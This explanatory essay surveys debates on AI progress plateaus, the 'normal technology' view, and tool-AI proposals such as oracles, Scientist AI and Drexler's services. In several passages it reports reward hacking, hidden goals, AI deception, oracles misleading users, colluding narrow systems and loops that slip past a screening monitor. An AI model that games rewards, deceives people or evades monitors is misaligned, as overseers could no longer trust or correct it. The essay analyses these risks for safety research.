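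Synthetic data also works better than CFG assumed. Epoch AI suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, including synthetic data and careful filtering. A data shortage is more plausible in specialist work, because developers cannot download a record of how a good hospital manager handles a difficult year. GO-Science expects the supply of such datasets in healthcare, science and public administration to matter more as public text runs out.

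### Money

Investors could lose patience before AI earns enough to justify its cost. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. Two more doublings would take it to $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the US economy's annual output, so spending cannot keep growing at its recent pace for long. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) links to Radar Digital's report of stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in cash.

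So far, though, the investment drought in Plateau has not happened. GO-Science reports that outside funding for AI companies grew by 40% in 2024 and by more than 200% in 2025. Large technology companies often pay for data centres out of past profits, which makes them less vulnerable to a panic than the internet start-ups of 2000 were. After a crash, somebody would probably buy the existing chips cheaply and keep using them. Both of GO-Science's slow scenarios include a market correction in 2028, but the market has mostly recovered by 2030.

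### Work that a computer cannot grade

Much of AI's recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that suits code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. But no program can reliably judge a business strategy or a new hypothesis.

A poor marking scheme can also teach the model to satisfy the marker instead of doing the task. This problem, known as reward hacking, is real, and CFG made it central to Plateau. Anthropic runs thousands of these training exercises, and Kaplan warns, according to 机器之心, that even one flawed reward can strengthen a model's tendency to chase scores.

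Developers can reply that skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to others, as judgement about experiments may have done. GO-Science accepts that AGI could arrive before 2030 if they do, or if developers find good ways to reward performance on tasks that are hard to check. But METR found in November that models could not design a useful new test of AI, which suggests that the carry-over is still weak. Recent events have weakened the case for this limit less than the case for limits on data or money. If progress slowed for this reason, AI would still advance in code and mathematics but stall in management or policy.

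### Limits of the current model design

One argument for a slowdown concerns learning from experience. It is stronger than researchers' long-standing argument that language models only recombine what they have read, which has been harder to defend since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Language models do not learn on the job as a new employee does, because their internal settings do not change while people use them. A model can read notes about earlier work, but it can process only a limited amount of text at once. GO-Science points out that developers can retrain a model, but that retraining may make it forget older skills. On this view, larger models would be more capable from the start but would still not improve with experience. GO-Science cites 2025 work by Zheng and by Mirzadeh for the possibility that the transformer has fundamental limits, in which case AGI could come significantly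 later than 2030.

Engineers have partial solutions. Memory functions save information from past conversations, and retrieval systems let a model look up relevant documents as it works. Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026, so lessons from one month's use could in principle go into the next model. It is unclear whether these methods are enough for most jobs. One test would be to give an AI the same job for a year and see whether it improves as much as a person would.

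### How to recognise a real plateau

Pretraining loss alone is a poor guide to progress in AI ability. It can miss improvements. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but 机器之心 reports that o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-4o scored 127. Loss can also overstate progress. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equal acceleration in ability, and researchers disagree about why, as Radar Digital reports.

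An index that combines many tests is a better way to detect a slowdown than any single test, provided that models still fail some of the tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best index score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's scores rose from 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to 186.3 for an unreleased model in November, so its progress did not plateau in 2026.

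A year or more of slower technical progress at several companies, while their research spending kept rising, would be convincing evidence of a technical plateau. If spending fell too, a lack of money might be the cause. Evaluators would also need access to unreleased models, because a company can hold its best work back. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, so a short gap in its releases in 2027 would be weak evidence of technical limits. Separate results for work that only experts can judge would show whether progress had stalled there while continuing in code and mathematics, which an index dominated by those two fields could miss.

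### Why harm could still grow

If the best models stopped improving, weaker developers would catch up. GO-Science estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months. Training could also keep getting cheaper. If the cost fell sixfold each year, an ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost under $500,000 in three years, which many criminal groups could afford.

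GO-Science gives Slow Burn and Open Frontier the same score for capability, 1 out of 5, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. The damage in Open Frontier comes largely from how widely the models spread and how much freedom people give them. A plateau would also give defenders time to repair software and institutions time to adapt, as happens in CFG's happier ending. But in both of GO-Science's slow scenarios, companies short of money also cut safety research.

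## The argument that AI spreads slowly and stays under ordinary control

AI could keep improving for years without quickly changing most people's lives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI's largest effects will take decades, and that people can stay in control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is trivial.

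They argue that a new ability matters little until somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. Organisations change most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. An AI's power to affect the world depends on its tools, access and authority as well as its intelligence. They conclude that people can limit this power with familiar safeguards, even while the AI's abilities keep growing.

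### From invention to everyday use

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits the path from laboratory to society into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of uplift | Unreliability; fitting a general method to a particular job |
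| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

Benchmarks cover only the top row. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. The second stage can take much longer than the first. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took over two decades because developers could not safely let an unreliable car practise on busy roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to resemble driving more than chess. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it one workplace at a time.

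Electricity is their main historical example. The economic historian Paul David found that factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. As Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email*, a typical factory had one huge steam engine, which drove closely packed machines through overhead shafts and belts. Owners often replaced the engine with a big electric motor and left everything else in place. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them rearrange the building around the flow of production. The change also required new ways of training and managing workers.

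One weakness of the analogy is that an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser, while a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), but reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose quickly once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports their claim that product design matters, but it also shows that a company can remove some barriers to adoption very quickly.

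The number of users can also overstate how much AI is used. In August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That much use would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of the estimate imply that people are 25% more productive while using AI. At that rate, they would have to use it for 20% of working hours to raise productivity by 5%.

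### Where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to check. For example, the medical-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

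In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects that this evidence covers only the most cautious users and argues that the boldest users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These doctors and lawyers did not need to wait for a hospital or law firm to buy a special system, because a chatbot can fit into existing work much as an assistant would.

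Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most tasks are mundane, even in high-risk professions. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider second opinions a sensible use, and expect malpractice law and professional codes to discourage reckless uses.

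The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to describe the same behaviour, and neither is recent. But even the lower figure means that many doctors were using a tool no regulator had approved for the purpose. Slow adoption is well documented for systems that institutions buy, but much less so for chatbots that professionals consult on their own. AI's effect on the economy depends on how the average person uses it, whereas an accident can result from one person's careless use.

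### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is confused. It places mice, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence, although nobody can measure intelligence that way across species. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people using AI.

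Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they dispute that more capable AI must gain power. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that a capable enough machine will acquire power, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from acquiring power.

They also predict that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. Fast calculation helps in chess, but an election depends on so many chance events that no amount of thought can remove most of the error in forecasting it. They expect trained teams of people with simple software to do about as well as any AI at forecasting geopolitical events and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

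The AI Futures Project sees no reason why forecasting ability should peak at the human level. Forecasters improved greatly between the 1980s and the 2020s, and at each point an observer could have mistaken the current best for the maximum. The group also defends the concept of superhuman intelligence by citing a 2017 paper that jokingly "proves" no machine can be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has several dimensions, but a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the improvement in human forecasting supports their view, because people improve by adopting better tools, including AI.

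The distinction between capability and power is sound. A brilliant adviser with no money, staff or authority can do little alone. But the distinction does not make superintelligence incoherent, because Bostrom's definition compares performance at mental tasks and does not mention power. Comparing AI with people who use AI is also uninformative if the people add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Their view therefore depends on how many kinds of work become like chess. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks every kind could, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing a job and train AI on the recordings. This method would work better for filing a tax return than for running a school, where feedback is slow.

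### Ordinary controls

If an AI's power depends on what people give it, engineers can borrow safeguards from other fields. For example, the security principle of least privilege would limit an agent that pays a company's bills to one account holding a week's money, and would prevent it from adding recipients. A circuit breaker would stop all payments if an hour's total passed a limit. Each payment would wait a day so that staff could cancel it, and auditors would check a sample every month. None of these safeguards requires anyone to understand the agent's goals or approve every payment.

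Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action an AI takes, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

Competition threatens these safeguards as well, because each has drawbacks. Holding payments for a day, for example, annoys suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to remove such bottlenecks "an ever-present temptation", but think that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable, and that regulation can deal with the rest. They cite driverless cars, where Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

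Their own counterexample is social media. A car crash is sudden and investigators can usually trace it to a product, but researchers still argue about what recommendation algorithms do to society, and regulators have been slow to act. Market pressure therefore protects people best against harm that is quick and traceable. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the possibility that several narrow systems could gradually take over a chief executive's decisions. The harm from that would be more like the harm from social media.

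The AI Futures Project accepts ordinary controls for AI near the human level but doubts that they would hold against superintelligence, much as a good password stops a common criminal but not a determined spy agency. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI to help. This dispute again depends on how capable the AI is, because the safeguards in the bill-paying example work only if the agent cannot find a gap that the engineers missed.

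Slow diffusion gives no protection against deliberate attacks, because a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise this themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were replying to Thompson (2026), who asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but not their optimism about safety. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a separate argument that defenders can use AI too and that society can become better at withstanding attacks.

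### Common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best humans while working faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Both wanted independent audits and opposed letting current AI control critical systems on its own.

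They still disagreed about how anyone could get to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would require long practice in the real world, and that people would outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The others expected rapid acceleration once AI automated AI research.

Some of the shared predictions already look too cautious. The statement describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that cannot work alone for long periods. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticised the company for withholding the code and for describing thousands of lines of instructions as a single prompt, but they accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no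 help. Both sides also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called it correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities would. They also announced a research organisation to study those bottlenecks.

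### What the 2026 figures can show

More than a billion people now use AI, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed an annual rate of $100 billion in July 2026. The number of users shows that access is no longer a barrier for much of the world, but it counts someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same as a programmer who uses agents all day. Revenue is better evidence of use, since customers rarely keep paying for something they never use, and growth this fast is hard to reconcile with slow early adoption. But companies also pay for experiments that later fail, and a subscription does not show that anyone has reorganised a department. The figures therefore provide evidence about the third stage in Narayanan's table, but little about the fourth.

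Productivity is closer to the fourth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, growth at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI had already transformed most work, growth should have been much faster. But the figure does not isolate AI's contribution. If AI still makes people 25% more productive while they use it, it would have added one point of the 2.1% if the share of working hours spent using it rose by four percentage points in a year, and almost nothing if that share hardly changed. Productivity might also stay low while companies learn and reorganise, as it did during electrification, so a modest figure now does not rule out large gains later.

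MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if other steps, such as testing or deciding what to build, had become the bottleneck. The study cannot show that the extra code was useless, because each release may contain more, and companies write a lot of software that they never release. It also cannot show how long the bottleneck will last if AI learns to do those other steps too.

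The pattern is similar inside Anthropic, where the amount of code rose eightfold while the pace of progress only about doubled. That is still a larger speedup than the joint statement implied when it predicted that partial automation would speed up AI research "but not dramatically so".

The longest test of this argument comes from employment. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades, and adds that nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. If that is right, AI's high ability alone is not enough for it to replace a profession. But radiology is only one profession, and it has strict licensing and legal liability, so it is weak evidence about less regulated work such as translation, where Narayanan and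 Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses.

### Does slow diffusion delay superintelligence or only its effects?

Most of the argument is about AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor state that it would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so slow adoption of AI in hospitals is not evidence that superintelligence is far away. An AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day training finishes. The AI Futures Project points out that the company needs no regulator's approval and that its staff are unusually good at using AI.

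Slow diffusion could delay superintelligence itself in two ways. It could reduce the revenue that helps fund the next generation of chips, though revenue is not short at present. More importantly, AI may be unable to learn some skills without years of practice in real workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this, so they do not expect strong AGI to come out of a laboratory. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in months, so driverless cars may have taken decades because past AI learned inefficiently from data. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations also contain some information about how people work.

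The reply is persuasive for skills that AI can practise on a computer, but less so where feedback is slow or private. Slow diffusion should therefore do little to delay a superhuman AI researcher, but it could delay an AI that is far better than people at virtually all mental tasks.

A superintelligence might also spread faster than earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project suggests that it could help overcome bureaucratic obstacles, and a system that learned a job the way a new employee does would require much less reorganisation than factories needed to adopt electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the AI, so a better design cannot remove them. This is truer of some limits than others. A drug designed by a superintelligence would still need years of trials in people, whereas office software could change as soon as a company's managers decided to trust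 it.

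## Keeping AI a tool by design

Narayanan and Kapoor would control a capable AI from outside, by limiting its access and authority. Other researchers want to build limits into the AI itself. They think AI can be very useful if it informs people and leaves the important decisions to them, so nobody needs to build an independent agent.

The same model could power three versions of a hypothetical research assistant for a medical team that studies lung scarring. The first version answers questions, such as which proteins seem to drive the disease. The second also proposes experiments. The third orders them from an automated laboratory.

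Five proposals would keep such a system a tool, and they restrict different things.

| Proposal | What the system does | What it must not do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Finds the best action and explains it | Carry out the action | Programmers leave out the step that acts |
| Oracle | Answers questions | Affect the world except through its answers | Confinement, and a goal limited to answering |
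| Comprehensive AI services | Performs many tasks through separate services | Merge into one agent with lasting goals | Each service has one task and a fixed budget |
| Scientist AI | Explains data and estimates probabilities | Prefer one outcome in the world to another | The training method, and a second copy that blocks risky answers |
| AI "inside the Gates" | Almost anything short of AGI | Combine high autonomy, generality and ability | Guarantees about the software, backed by law |

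### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but only displays them, so the driver is free to go another way.

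*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definition of the difference between the two. In the first step, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity. In the second, the tool summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and he expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

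A research assistant of this kind might calculate that blocking a certain protein would reduce scarring the most, print its reasons and stop. If the plan were monstrous, somebody would notice. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that has to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Anyone who read the list would reject the plan to kill everyone.

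Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that much of the difficulty lies in the calculation and the summary, which a tool and an agent both have to do. A machine that plans better than people has to find plans by methods its programmers did not foresee. Researchers needed new algorithms and about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position. To beat people at problems like that, a tool would have to do original research and write its own code.

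The summary is hard to design because programmers have to define what makes one good. If the tool is designed to make predictions that come true, its predictions can cause the outcomes they describe. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain, the patient believes it and dies by suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the tool is designed to produce good outcomes instead, it may give people false information because believing it would lead them to act well.

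Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. His example was a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a cancer-curing protein, when nobody can verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. But the team could make the protein and see what it does to cells. The objection is much stronger for a claim that a drug will be safe over 20 years of use than for claims a laboratory can test.

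An accurate summary can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen relays the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool may not mention a plan's most important drawback. The lung team might read a correct account of how a compound reduces scarring and never learn that it damages fertility, because nobody asked.

### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, it may have a goal, such as giving correct answers, so its builders have to confine it. Bostrom examined the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and, according to Branwen, thought that oracles would be easy to confine and that some of their answers would be easy to check. For example, some mathematical problems are very hard to solve but have solutions that anyone can verify in seconds.

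Bostrom worried that, to answer well, an oracle might steer users toward easy questions or use its answers to make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. Even if an oracle were perfectly safe, its owner could misuse it.

An oracle can affect events even if it has no such strategy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses predictions that change the outcome they describe. Suppose the research assistant predicts that a drug trial will recruit too few patients. The sponsor withdraws in response, recruitment collapses, and the prediction comes true. If the assistant had predicted success, the sponsor might have stayed and the trial might have recruited enough patients. Either prediction could have been correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the assistant gives.

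One remedy is to ask the assistant how many patients would join if nobody ever saw its answer. The assistant then has no self-fulfilling prophecies to choose between. But the sponsor wants to know what will happen when people do read the forecast, so the safer question is sometimes less useful.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers usually imagined superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals, an idea they took from idealised models of human decision makers. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services.

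For the lung team, one service would search the literature, another would design molecules and a third would predict which ones are poisonous. Each would deliver its result and stop. The scientists would plan how to cure the disease, so none of the services would have to.

The limit comes mostly from ordinary engineering. A company that wants a toxicity prediction has no reason to pay for a system that also has long-term goals. But nothing in Drexler's model prevents someone from building an agent out of the services, and he did not claim otherwise. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he describes the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

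AI companies now train one general model and sell it for thousands of purposes, so the literature service and the toxicity service may be the same model with different instructions. Each request can still be a bounded task, but the system behind a narrow service is no longer necessarily narrow.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. It would combine a world model, which generates theories of cause and effect that fit the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

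The Scientist AI proposal is based on the argument that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, ways to act, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only action would be to report a probability, and its training would avoid giving it goals. A chess program is trained to win, whereas Scientist AI would be trained only to match a fixed set of data, so changing the world would not improve its score. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it hard to pursue a plan.

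Scientist AI would average the predictions of the theories that fit the data instead of choosing one. Suppose two theories of a new compound explain the data equally well, but one implies a 20% chance of liver damage and the other implies none. Scientist AI should report 10%. An ordinary model could learn only the harmless theory and report a risk near zero, because both theories score equally well in training.

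It could also help to choose experiments by calculating which result would reduce uncertainty the most. If the team gives two theories even odds, the expected gain from an experiment with a positive or negative result is

information gain = H(result) − H(result, given the theory)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose one experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under the first theory and 10% under the second. It yields about 0.53 bits. Another, with chances of 60% and 40%, yields about 0.03 bits, so the first teaches the team roughly 18 times as much. People would then decide whether to run it. The most informative experiment might be a dangerous one, so Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system screen the proposals.

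Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden goals are less likely because a theory with a secret agenda takes longer to write down. Their method halves a theory's initial probability for every extra bit of length, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less likely. They say this threat needs more research. A larger uncertainty is whether anyone can build the system at full scale, since researchers had tried the methods only on short theories in particular fields. As a first step, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt existing language models to screen the actions of other AI, although those models learned by imitating people, who have goals.

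### Aguirre's plan

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre would rule out AI that fully combines high autonomy, generality and ability. He wants all other AI to stay under human control, by which he means that people are closely involved in what the system does and keep the key decisions. Where a system acts alone, its builders must guarantee the limits on its actions. A guarantee consists of a number, such as the probability of a failure, and a reason to believe the number. Aguirre hopes that engineers will eventually supply many of these reasons as mathematical proofs, as they already can for simple properties of short programs.

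In the third version of the research assistant, the ordering program might be a few hundred lines long, and engineers could try to prove that it never sends an order without a scientist's digital signature. If they succeeded, that limit would hold however clever the model became, as long as the model could not get hold of the signature or reach the laboratory another way. The proof would not show that the experiment was wise or that the scientist had read the order.

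Aguirre concedes that cures would come later without AGI and that this is a real drawback. He argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas a mistake made in haste could be permanent. But the benefit would come too late for the lung patients who would die during the wait. The argument therefore depends on how much AI tools can do in the meantime and how dangerous it would be to build AGI sooner.

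In March 2025, he also wrote that tools are "probably" manageable only while they remain about as powerful as the best systems then available. The best models have become far more capable since, so his assurance covers much less of AI now than it did then.

### Where the research assistant stops being a tool

The assistant stops being a tool and becomes an agent when it can order an experiment that no scientist has decided to run, regardless of how many experiments it orders or what they cost. If a scientist reads and approves a list of 96 tests, the assistant is still a tool, because the scientist has decided to run all 96. It becomes an agent if the scientist gives it $50,000 a month and tells it to find a way to reduce scarring, because the assistant then chooses the experiments.

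By this standard the second version is a tool, and so is a third version that waits for approval. But if the scientists approve every proposal without reading it, the second version is only nominally a tool.

Turning a tool into an agent takes very little engineering. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, and then carry out the answers. For the lung team, a short program could ask the AI for the most informative experiment, send it to the laboratory, add the result to the next question and repeat. The program would store everything the AI was supposed to forget, while the model stayed unchanged.

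Bengio and colleagues' defence is again the second copy, which would withhold any answer whose chance of causing harm is too high. This should work best against a single dangerous order, but a loop can place thousands of orders that each look safe. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, 1,000 independent orders just under the limit carry a combined risk of nearly 10%. The second copy would need to assess the whole series, which requires the kind of record that Scientist AI avoids keeping. They accept that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

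### The Foresight Institute's pathway to 2035

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, presents two scenarios for 2035, including one in which tool AI succeeds. In that scenario, developers build powerful, controllable systems, often narrow ones, and avoid "too much general or agentic intelligence". The systems speed up science and other work while people continue to exercise judgement. Petrini and Erkers wanted to explore whether narrow AI could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI.

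They based the scenario on interviews with specialists, nearly all of whom preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term. Erkers thinks most of them saw it as temporary, leaving society free to build AGI later with better preparation. Their preference is some evidence that this future is attractive, but not that it is likely, and the scenario is not a forecast.

The Existential Hope Podcast's *Tools or Agents?* (2025), an interview with Aguirre, names incentives, liability and design choices as ways to steer toward keeping AI a tool. Liability could strongly affect which systems companies buy. Suppose an autonomous laboratory agent saves a drug company $2 million a year compared with a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 million of damage. If the company has to pay for the damage, the expected cost is $3 million a year, which is more than the agent saves, so the company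 would do better to buy the tool unless someone else is liable.

Tools would also have to be good enough that few people feel deprived of AGI, and competitors abroad would have to accept similar limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre* adds limits on access, external safeguards and international cooperation to these conditions. Tools would still displace some workers, so the scenario includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens.

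The pathway has become harder to follow since Foresight published it in August 2025, because companies have kept improving agents. But political support for it may have grown. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), a statement by a broad coalition, rejects what it calls a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decision-making roles.

### Why tools tend to become agents

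Branwen thinks tool AI is unstable because agents are worth more to buyers and end up more intelligent.

Buyers want finished work. In Branwen's example, people want driving directions only because they want to arrive, preferably without driving. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the process down, and the delay matters more as everything else gets faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions.

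The same arithmetic applies to the lung team. Suppose a round of experiments takes ten days, eight for laboratory work and two for a scientist's approval. Dropping the approval would make rounds 1.25 times as fast. If automation cut the laboratory work to 0.8 days, dropping the approval would shorten a round from 2.8 days to 0.8, making rounds 3.5 times as fast. Approving experiments in batches would relieve some of the pressure to drop approval. That pressure is also much weaker where the slow step is physical, since a two-week review adds little more than 1% to a three-year trial in patients.

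Branwen's argument about intelligence is more original. An AI learns more from some data than from other data, so one that can choose its data, decide how long to think and run its own experiments should learn faster than one that can't. He notes that concentrating measurements on the quantities that are hardest to estimate can sometimes work 50% better than dividing them evenly. He also offers a short proof that, with enough training data, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

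This proof compares ideal systems and doesn't establish which is safer or cheaper to build. Branwen also defines actions very broadly, to include a network's choice of which parts of an image to examine closely, and a tool can do that without affecting anybody. Choosing experiments is closer to what an agent does, but the second version of the research assistant does that too. Most of the gain in learning comes from choosing the right experiment, regardless of who orders it. Keeping a scientist in between mainly slows the team down.

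Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool, is less passive than it seems. Branwen points out that its directions change the traffic because so many drivers follow them, and can make some roads worse for everyone.

### Testing the argument against the market

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's default as a testable prediction. For several years, events seemed to support it. Language models became far more general than earlier AI by learning to predict text, with almost no ability to act, and companies sold them as chatbots. This seemed to count against the claim that a highly intelligent system needs agency.

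Since then the market has moved in the direction Branwen predicted. Companies connected the same models to tools, trained them by trial and error on long tasks, and now sell agents that complete whole software projects. Anthropic also lets AI lead a growing share of its own research. Developers clearly had strong reasons to move from tools to agents, and a general chatbot was not a stable stopping point.

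The evidence is weaker outside software. A programmer can run automatic tests on an agent's code and discard it if it fails, so letting the agent act carries little risk. An automated laboratory uses up money and tissue samples, and an error in a patient's treatment may be permanent. Buyers in these fields could reasonably keep a person in charge for longer. Companies are also making their choices under laws that rarely make them pay for harm to others, which supporters of the tool pathway want to change.

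The TasteVal experiments are relevant to the intelligence argument because they separated choosing experiments from carrying them out. The best model chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts, so a system can be excellent at choosing experiments without carrying them out. But the developer had already trained that model to work as an agent, and nobody knows whether a model without that training would choose as well.

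### Many narrow systems joined together

A group of limited systems may also behave like one general agent. Suppose the lung team connects five services, one each to search the literature, propose targets, design molecules, predict toxicity and order tests. If the test results go straight back to the first service, the group can run a research programme by itself, although no single service could. Bengio and colleagues consider narrow systems safer than general agents but warn that the narrow systems might collude.

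Supporters of composite systems reply that people can inspect the parts and the links between them. A single large model has no such links to inspect. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre accepts that the whole system may be general and highly capable, as long as no opaque component comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the components work together. If the toxicity service sends its predictions to the molecule designer as readable text, a scientist can read what passed between them and replace one without changing the other.

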